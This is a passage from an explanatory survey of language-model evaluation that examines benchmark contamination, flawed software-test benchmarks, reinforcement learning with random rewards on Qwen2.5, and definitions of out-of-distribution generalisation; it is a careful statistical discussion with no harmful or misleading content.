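With the usual prompt, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K (by more than 1.96 standard errors, the 5% criterion). Chance alone would produce one or two. But a model's result often depended on the prompt. With another prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K, 12 models did significantly worse, and only five did so with both prompts. DeepSeekMath 7B scored 19% on GSM8K with one prompt and 76% with the other, so the answer format can matter far more than the choice of test.

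The strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their developers may have been more careful about contamination, or that these models could solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They prefer the second explanation because Mistral Large was, by their account, the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model. Their table weakens this argument a little, since a much smaller Mistral model, 7B Instruct v0.2, scored only 0.9 points lower on the new set with the usual prompt. A strong model also has less room to gain from leaked answers.

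Leaked test items are probably not the only cause of the lower scores. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test questions tended to lose more points on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd lost 7 points although it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the system used to reward its reasoning passed on information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models, whose published training data contained a few GSM8K items, did about equally well on both sets. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

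Even models that scored much lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K could solve new problems. Phi-2 still solved half of GSM1k, so its GSM8K score overstated its ability but reflected some real skill.

### Two years of the same competition

Annual competitions provide new problems similar to earlier ones, but some years are harder than others. Balunovic and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using human contestants' scores. Suppose contestants at a given rank scored 50% on the 2025 paper and 55% on the 2024 paper. A model that scores 50% on the 2025 paper should then score about 55% on the 2024 paper. If it scores 70%, the unexplained excess is 15 points.

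Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME, the American high-school exam, than this method predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points higher. The excess was much smaller on the HMMT, the harder university-run tournament. Balunovic and colleagues think the HMMT is less likely to be in training data because it is less well known. They conclude that most leading models' scores on AIME 2024 were contaminated.

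This is strong evidence for QwQ-Preview-32B, because 60 points is far too much for chance. It is weaker for a typical model, because an excess of 15 points is only four or five of the 30 problems on each AIME, which could be luck. Most of the models were above the line, but that adds little evidence because they all took the same two exams. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than people, nearly every model would score too high on them. Human scores correct only for how hard the problems are for people, and different problems may be hard for models. The HMMT comparison makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

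Some problems in the newer paper also had near copies online. Any help from those copies would have raised the 2025 scores and made the excess look smaller.

### How long does a new test stay new?

A test is new only to models trained before it appeared. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 88.3% on HMMT 2025, above the figures for the top 1% of human contestants (84.4% and 66.8%). But GPT-5 came out months after both competitions, so it could have been trained on the problems. MathArena, the project run by Balunovic and colleagues, marks such results with a warning.

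Some benchmarks add new items regularly. LiveBench does this for several subjects, including mathematics, programming and data analysis. LiveAoPSBench instead lets a tester select forum problems from a particular period, but according to Balunovic and colleagues it has no problems from 2025, so it can't provide a clean test of later models. Scale AI kept GSM1k private at first, but committed to publishing it by June 2025.

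Tests renewed with fresh competition problems are small, because few competitions are hard enough for the best models and each has few problems. MathArena's four competitions with numerical answers had 130 problems in total, which was too few to narrow GPT-5's rank beyond first to fourth. Balunovic and colleagues expected the best models to solve almost every problem in such competitions, possibly as early as 2026. Once that happens, new sets of the same difficulty can't show which of the best models is better, though they can still show whether a model is contaminated.

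### New names and numbers

Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates in which a program could change the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 sets of 100. In further versions, they added one or two clauses that made the questions harder, or a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer.

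| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 57.4% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

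Changing only the names made little difference to average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. The researchers reported that 21 of 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on the altered sets. They suggest contamination as one explanation, and argue more broadly that the models match patterns from training and don't reason formally.

Phi-3.5 Mini scored 5.9 points lower on average when the names and numbers changed, but whether this drop is statistically significant depends on how its uncertainty is calculated. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 new scores. The average of the new scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so by this calculation the drop is about 12 standard errors.

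But the original score comes from only 100 questions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argue that a significance test should also allow for the uncertainty in that score. For Phi-3.5 Mini, this raises the standard error of the difference to 3.3 points, so the drop is only 1.8 standard errors, short of the usual criterion. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, though they don't share them.

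Each altered question has an original with the same structure, so the natural comparison is question by question. Neither calculation makes full use of this. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* makes that comparison for 20 open models, using a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. It finds that the reported drops are often statistically weak and that biases in the dataset explain part of them, though it also identifies some specific ways models fail.

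The number of models whose scores dropped is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those were slightly easier than the altered ones, most models would score lower on the altered ones. The results table also gives the same altered score, 74.6%, for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, although they scored 61% and 74% on the original questions. Several other pairs have identical entries too, so some of these rows may be errors.

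For the strongest models in 2024, there was little to explain. GPT-4o's score was practically unchanged, and o1-mini's rose.

### An irrelevant clause

Scores drop much more when a question includes an irrelevant clause, and chance can't explain these drops. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

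This is a weakness, but not clear evidence of contamination. A model that had never seen GSM8K could make the same mistake if it had learned from other school problems that every number matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest something similar about training data. In ConStat's terms, described below, the models may have overlearned a type of problem rather than particular questions.

Some of the questions are also debatable. One asks how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably wonder why the question mentions it. o1-preview and o1-mini both subtracted the donated items. o1-preview made a clearer mistake on another question, which gives current prices and adds that they were 10% lower last year. It used last year's prices.

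Some models improved a lot when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, but others did about as badly as before. These results are all from 2024, so they don't show how often current models make this mistake.

### Changes that call for another method

Changing the numbers in a problem usually leaves the solution method unchanged, so a model that has memorised the method can still use it. Balunovic and colleagues therefore argue that altering problems doesn't fully remove contamination. *MATH-Perturb* (Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on more demanding alterations, which it calls hard perturbations.

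An invented example shows why a small change to a question can matter so much. To count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, a solver can add the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, then subtract the 6 multiples of 15 (3 × 5), which leaves 47. If the question changes to 4 or 5, the same method works with 20 in place of 15. If it changes to 4 or 6, multiplying the two numbers no longer works, because the smallest number divisible by both is 12, not 24. The correct answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33, but a solver who multiplies 4 by 6 and subtracts the 4 multiples of 24 gets 37.

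A model that answers 37 has applied a familiar method where it doesn't fit. But the altered question is also harder than the original, because it requires noticing that 4 and 6 share a factor. A drop in score on such questions is therefore poor evidence of contamination unless similar models that weren't trained on the originals drop less.

### ConStat: comparing the drop with other models

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, build this comparison into the definition of contamination. In their view, a model is contaminated if its score on a benchmark is significantly higher than its score on a similar reference benchmark would predict. It doesn't matter how the score became too high. The estimated effect is

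δ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M)),

where S(M) is the model's score on the original benchmark and S_ref(M) is its score on the reference. H is a function that converts a score on the reference into the expected score on the original, based on a group of other models.

Suppose five of these other models score 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on the reference. Their scores on the original, also sorted from lowest to highest, are 20%, 28%, 37%, 48% and 62%, so the original is harder. A new model scores 60% on the reference, the middle of the first list, so its expected score on the original is the middle of the second, 37%. If it actually scores 72%, δ is 72 − 37 = 35 percentage points. In practice, ConStat fits a smooth curve through the scores of more models, then repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the models and questions to test whether chance could explain the result.

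The failures ConStat can detect depend on the reference it uses. Reworded test items reveal models that depend on the exact wording, new items of the same kind reveal gains limited to particular questions, and another benchmark for the same skill reveals gains limited to one benchmark. This last failure is close to what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation.

To check ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated models by finetuning them on half of a benchmark. ConStat detected 98% of these models when it used new items. When it used reworded items, it detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording. Its estimates also agreed well with the true score gap between the half used for finetuning and the held-out half (r² = 0.94).

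On published models, the results are less clear. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, ConStat estimated an effect of 8.3 points, with a lower bound of 4.5. In the GSM1k comparison, the model had almost the same GSM8K score but scored only 2.7 points lower on GSM1k, a drop that chance could explain. ConStat compares Mistral with other models, while the GSM1k result is the difference between Mistral's own two scores. The new questions also differed, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote ConStat's and people wrote those in GSM1k. It is hard to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

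By design, ConStat doesn't show why a score is too high. A developer may have trained on the test items, trained on many similar ones, or chosen the version of the model with the best score, and δ could be the same in each case. ConStat also can't detect contamination shared by all the models in the comparison, because that raises the expected score too.

Differences between the benchmarks can also produce a large δ. Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than would be predicted from its results on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the answer format is the cause. Models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K but had to choose immediately among several options on MathQA, which could particularly disadvantage a small model trained for reasoning.

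Conversely, contamination that teaches a more general skill doesn't count as contamination under ConStat's definition. In the MBPP experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, ConStat would probably not detect contamination if HumanEval were the reference, because the reworded copies raised the HumanEval score even more. That result is reasonable for someone choosing a programming model, but it wouldn't show whether the model had seen the test.

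### Software tests with broken items

A low score on any version of a test can also come from errors in the test itself. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from public Python projects that developers widely used to measure programming ability. A model receives the description of an issue and the project's code, and its fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported both broken tests and contamination.

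To look for broken tests, OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. One imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix fails if it gives that function another name. Other tests checked for features that the model had not been asked to add.

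If those 82 problems were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The slowdown near the top may therefore be weak evidence about the models' ability, whether or not the test is contaminated.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions. Gemini produced the exact rule that one fix had changed when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have accidentally revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand.

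The two faults can make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added around version 4.1. A model that has memorised details of the real project can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail without them. However, release notes are ordinary documentation, and a human expert on the software might also have known about the parameter.

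The 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark, so recall on them could have added at most 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. OpenAI gives no estimate for the other problems and doesn't say how many each model could recall. Its claim that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the published examples don't show how large that effect is.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because models showed fewer and milder signs of contamination on it under the same questioning, and none reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of broken tasks rather than contamination. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, found flaws in 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%), and engineers found flaws in 249 (34.1%).

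These flaws can lower or raise scores, because some tests reject correct programs and others check so little that incomplete programs pass. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers judged 482 tasks sound, so by their count the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests were the flaw they named most often in 9.4% of the tasks, or about 69, which leaves at least 36 passes that weak tests alone don't explain. The model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirements, or the engineers may have been too strict. Neither the pass rate alone nor a lower score on new tasks with the same flaws could distinguish between these explanations.

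## Does reinforcement learning teach reasoning or bring out answers already seen?

Contamination also affects research on training methods, because researchers judge a method by how much it raises a benchmark score. In 2025 this led to a dispute about reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a standard way to train models in mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the successful answers more probable. In GRPO, the method most of these studies use, an answer i with reward rᵢ gets the weight

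Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of those rewards).

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers get a weight of about +1.7 and wrong ones get about −0.6. Positive weights raise an answer's probability and negative weights lower it. The program checks only the final answer, so a model earns the same reward whether it worked the answer out or remembered it.

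### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using progressively worse signals in place of the correct answers. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 points |
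| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer inside the required box | +13.8 points |

Many of the wrong answers used in training were close to the right ones, so rewarding them may have reinforced mostly sound reasoning. This makes the gain from training on them less surprising. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that training sets of supposedly wrong answers can contain correct ones, which the study rechecked its labels to remove.

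The effect of the coin-toss reward is harder to explain. The weights it gives to right answers and to wrong answers both average zero, so it can't favour the right ones. It also didn't help Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or OLMo 2 7B.

This was a problem because many papers had drawn their conclusions mainly from Qwen models. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that use very little correct feedback. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on other model families.

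### Completing problems from their first words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often a model reproduced the rest exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: completed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: answered | Llama 3.1 8B: completed | Llama 3.1 8B: answered |
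|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AMC (school competitions) | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath (2022) | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

One MATH-500 problem is to count the whole numbers n above 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n must divide 24. Given the first 40% of the text, which doesn't mention 2²⁴, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question and answered 7, while Llama generated a different question.

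The completion rates are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 trained on MATH-500, since few people could guess the exact ending of half the problems. The drop to zero on the two newest benchmarks fits this. The AIME 2024 results also suggest memorisation, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 4 of the 30 problems correctly whether it was given the whole text or only the first 80%, 60% or 40%. On AIME 2025 it solved 5 of 30 from the full text, so it has some skill at new problems, but it solved none from the first 60%.

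The base Llama model's answer rates are a poor comparison, because it solved only 1.6% of MATH-500 even with the full problems. The instruction-tuned version solved 43.6% with the full text and 15.0% with the first 60% of each problem. Evidently, some partial problems contain enough information for a good guess, or some were in Llama's training data too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still kept a far larger share of its full-text score, which fell from 72.2% to 53.6%.

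The newer Qwen3 base models showed the same pattern. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems and none from AIME 2025.

### How much of the gain came from the prompt?

Wu and colleagues' 72.2% is well above the 49.4% from which Shao and colleagues started, mostly because of the chat template, a fixed wrapper of markers and instructions that developers put around a user's message. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with its official template and 72.2% without it.

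Random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4% to 70.8%, slightly below the untrained model's score without a template. The training may therefore have done little more than make up for an unsuitable prompt. Correct rewards raised the score to 78.5%, about 6 points above the untrained model's best. With 500 problems, that difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so correct rewards probably added something, although the two scores come from different studies.

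Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the score the model gets from a good prompt without that training. A low starting score could also explain part of the lead that Wang and Heckel reported for reasoning models finetuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

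### Fresh arithmetic problems

To rule out recall, Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems.

Many answers are long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. The researchers gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b, the reward was

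r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.5 earns 0.75 and an answer of 8,500 earns about 0.5.

Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers made training unstable, and the small gains they gave on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. Performance collapsed when better answers received lower rewards.

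With correct rewards, the trained model also beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained one. This suggests that training did more than make the model's best existing answers more frequent. But the score measures how close an answer is to the correct one, so part of the improvement could come from handling decimals more carefully.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. They argue that if strong mathematical ability were the cause, random rewards should also have helped on clean problems. This counts against a general ability as the cause, but random rewards could instead strengthen a habit that helps with competition problems and does not help with long arithmetic.

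### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues proposed one such habit, writing Python code when answering maths problems. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

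They then tested whether code caused the improvement. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the reward for wrong answers helped on MATH-500 as much as before, although the reward for boxed answers stopped working.

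Random rewards might strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, a limit in GRPO that blocks further changes once a token's probability has moved too far from its earlier value. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, so random increases and decreases roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68, but its upper limit would be 1.02, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases but no increases for tokens that are already likely, which makes them more likely.

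This mechanism would strengthen a memorised answer just as well as a habit of writing code. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the mechanism in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal. They think random rewards do less damage to a model that is already accurate, because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck.

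### A search for memorised answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for recall inside the model. They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with rewards for wrong answers, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo.

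They copied internal values from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked whether its accuracy recovered. Accuracy recovered for layers up to 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. From this and other measurements, they concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this region, they could raise or lower scores on the benchmarks they considered contaminated.

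This is good evidence that those neurons contribute to the gain, but weaker evidence that they retrieve memorised answers. The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. A question that the model solved by switching to code or fixing its answer format would also count as leaked. The researchers also chose MinervaMath as a contaminated benchmark because its score changed so much, yet Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of the MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of each.

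### Which explanation fits which result?

Memorised answers best explain the completion rates on MATH-500. They also fit the difference between two AIME exams in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Random rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which was too recent to be in Qwen2.5's training data, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, a gain of 10 points is only about three problems on a 30-problem exam.

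An existing habit better explains why a sentence about Python could raise the score without training, and why scores on MinervaMath improved with so little sign of memorised text. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which memorised final answers could not explain.

Both explanations can be true of the same answer. In one example, the model had to find the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short Python program and then the program's supposed output, 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 16 significant figures. A model that can't run code is unlikely to have calculated so many digits. It had more probably trained on a text containing this number, so the habit of writing code may have helped it recall the result.

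### Random rewards can help on new problems too

Later studies weaken the claim that contamination is necessary for gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues also found such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic task, although Llama almost never wrote code before or after training.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the clearest evidence, because they tested on newly generated school arithmetic. They applied reinforcement learning to versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its original training:

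- After 34 billion tokens, correct and random rewards both added about half a point.
- At the end of the main pretraining phase, after 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5%, and random rewards added 4.3.
- Shortly into mid-training, a later phase with more selective data, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

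Leaked answers can't explain the last result, since the test problems were new. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, the score still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The training apparently made the model better at using skills that the instruction called for.

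However, the effect of random rewards was inconsistent. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average produced most of the gain. Across 12 versions of the model from mid-training, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. The mid-training data also included task-focused material, so the model may have practised similar arithmetic.

### What remains of the Qwen results

For Qwen2.5, a higher score on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a training method improves reasoning. The model had very probably trained on many of the problems, its starting score depended heavily on the prompt, and rewarding its answers by coin toss produced most of the gain that came from rewarding correct ones. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that such gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They recommend testing methods on several model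 families.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning only brings out memorised answers, because correct rewards also produced large gains on clean arithmetic in both Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. The arithmetic problems were generated and narrow, so the tests don't establish how far the improvement extends. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the model of the same name, introduced reinforcement learning data for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat to allow cleaner tests in more areas. The developers filtered this data against the model's earlier training data. Filtering can miss copies, as the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's other reinforcement learning data showed.

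It is still uncertain how much of a gain on uncontaminated problems is new skill. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo 2 that both scored 3.5% on the new arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other 55%. The second had evidently acquired something in pretraining that its initial score did not show, and reinforcement learning made it usable. Mao and colleagues suggest giving models many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. If a model sometimes solved the same problems beforehand, the training has mainly made it more reliable.

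## What would count as generalising beyond the training distribution?

A model that trains on arithmetic problems generated by a program and then solves new ones from the same program has generalised, but only within its training distribution. People who ask whether language models can reason usually want to know whether they can also solve problems unlike those in training. To test this, a researcher has to specify how the test problems should differ from the training problems.

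### The same population or another one

Statistical learning theory has a precise answer for simple cases. Suppose that the training items are independent samples from a population P, and that training picks whichever of m candidate models makes the fewest errors on them. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. Let R̂(f) be a model's error rate on the n training items, and R_P(f) its expected error rate on new items from P. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

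R_P(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln m + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 training items and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.022. The chosen model's error rate on new items is therefore very unlikely to exceed its training error by more than 2.2 percentage points. The guarantee gets weaker with more candidates, because one of them is more likely to fit the training items by luck.

The guarantee covers only new items from P. If the test items come from another population Q, the error can also rise by as much as the distance between the two populations:

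R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + TV(P, Q).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of problems. It runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with no overlap. Suppose 90% of the training problems are additions in base 10 and 10% are in base 8, while the test has half of each. TV is then 0.4. A model that gets wrong 1% of the base-10 problems and 30% of the base-8 problems has an error rate of 3.9% on the training mix and 15.5% on the test. The error rate rises by 11.6 points, well within the 40 that the bound allows.

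If the test is entirely in base 9, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. But the bound doesn't predict failure, since a model that had learned how carrying works in any base could still get every answer right. "Out of distribution" covers both a slight change in the mix of problems and a kind of problem that never occurs in training.

### What population did a language model train on?

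Nobody has specified the training distribution P for a language model, and neither of two possible definitions gives a useful boundary. If P is the corpus itself, almost every new question is outside it, but if P is everything people might have written, almost nothing is, because somebody could have written an exercise in base 9.

Asking how common a kind of problem is in the corpus is more informative, but outsiders can count such problems only when the corpus is public.

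Some researchers avoid claiming that their tests are outside the training distribution. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave models familiar tasks with unusual rules, but say they don't guarantee that the unusual versions were absent from pretraining. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports how often its four test languages occur in public code, but doesn't claim that they are formally new to the models.

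### Does a new point lie between the old ones?

Critics sometimes say that neural networks only interpolate, meaning that they fill in the gaps between training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a standard geometric definition, under which a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is a triangle. An image with 1,000 pixels is a point in 1,000 dimensions.

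In high dimensions, nearly every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data. A point inside the hull must be within the range of the training data in every direction. With 999 training points, a new point from the same population has a 99.8% chance of being within range on any one measurement, but only a 13.5% chance of being within range on all of 1,000 independent measurements. The chance of being inside the hull is even lower, because the point must also be within range on every weighted sum of the measurements.

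Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points tends to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and to 0 if there are fewer. This threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100 and 6 × 10²⁷ for d = 200.

The researchers also tested an image network's learned internal representation, which describes each picture with 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of these numbers, 90% of the test images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, were inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

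These were ordinary test images, on which such networks do well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model generalises. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when the training and test data share a distribution. So the claim that networks only interpolate is false if taken literally. But this isn't evidence that they can handle new kinds of problem, because an image just outside the hull may look very much like a training image.

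Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that in the last hidden layer of typical networks, most test points lie inside the convex hull of the training data, but that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than hull membership does. This supports the everyday use of "interpolation" to mean doing well near the training examples, but anyone who uses the word this way has to say how they measure closeness. Closeness is hard to measure for text, since changing one number in a mathematics problem can call for a different method.

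### Four claims and the tests they need

It is easier to test a specific claim about what is new to the model. Here are four, from weakest to strongest, for a model that has practised on MBPP's Python exercises:

| The model can handle | Example | Test needed |
|---|---|---|
| A new item | An MBPP exercise it has not seen | Held-out items, with their duplicates also kept out of training |
| A new benchmark for the same skill | HumanEval | A control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance and still has room to improve |
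| A new combination of skills | Two familiar operations that never occur together in training | Training data known to contain each part but not the combination, and a separate test of each part |
| A new skill | A programming language invented for the test | Rules that first appear in the prompt, a search of the training data for close relatives, and a count of the examples given |

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. In the MuSR experiment, for example, performance improved on held-out mysteries but not on the control benchmark. Testing the stronger claims also requires knowing more about the training data, so the best-controlled tests use small models that researchers trained themselves. Even an invented programming language is only partly new, since it will probably have variables and loops like those in Python.

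### Small models trained on lines and waves

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a 9.5-million-parameter model on sequences of numbers. Each sequence gave several inputs and outputs of a hidden function, and the model had to predict the output for the next input. In one experiment, half the functions were straight lines and half were waves. The model learned to tell from the examples which type of function had produced them, and predicted both types well.

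The researchers then tested the model on weighted sums of a line and a wave, a new combination of familiar parts. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated but erratic when both mattered. The model also failed on waves with extreme frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training functions would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

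The failure on sums is less damaging than it looks, because a statistician who knew that every function was either a line or a wave would also have no basis for predicting a sum. The model had learned its training population accurately, and nothing in that population suggested that functions could be added together. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried to train a version that read the numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but couldn't get it to learn, so it is unclear how far the result applies to text.

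### New combinations of two letter operations

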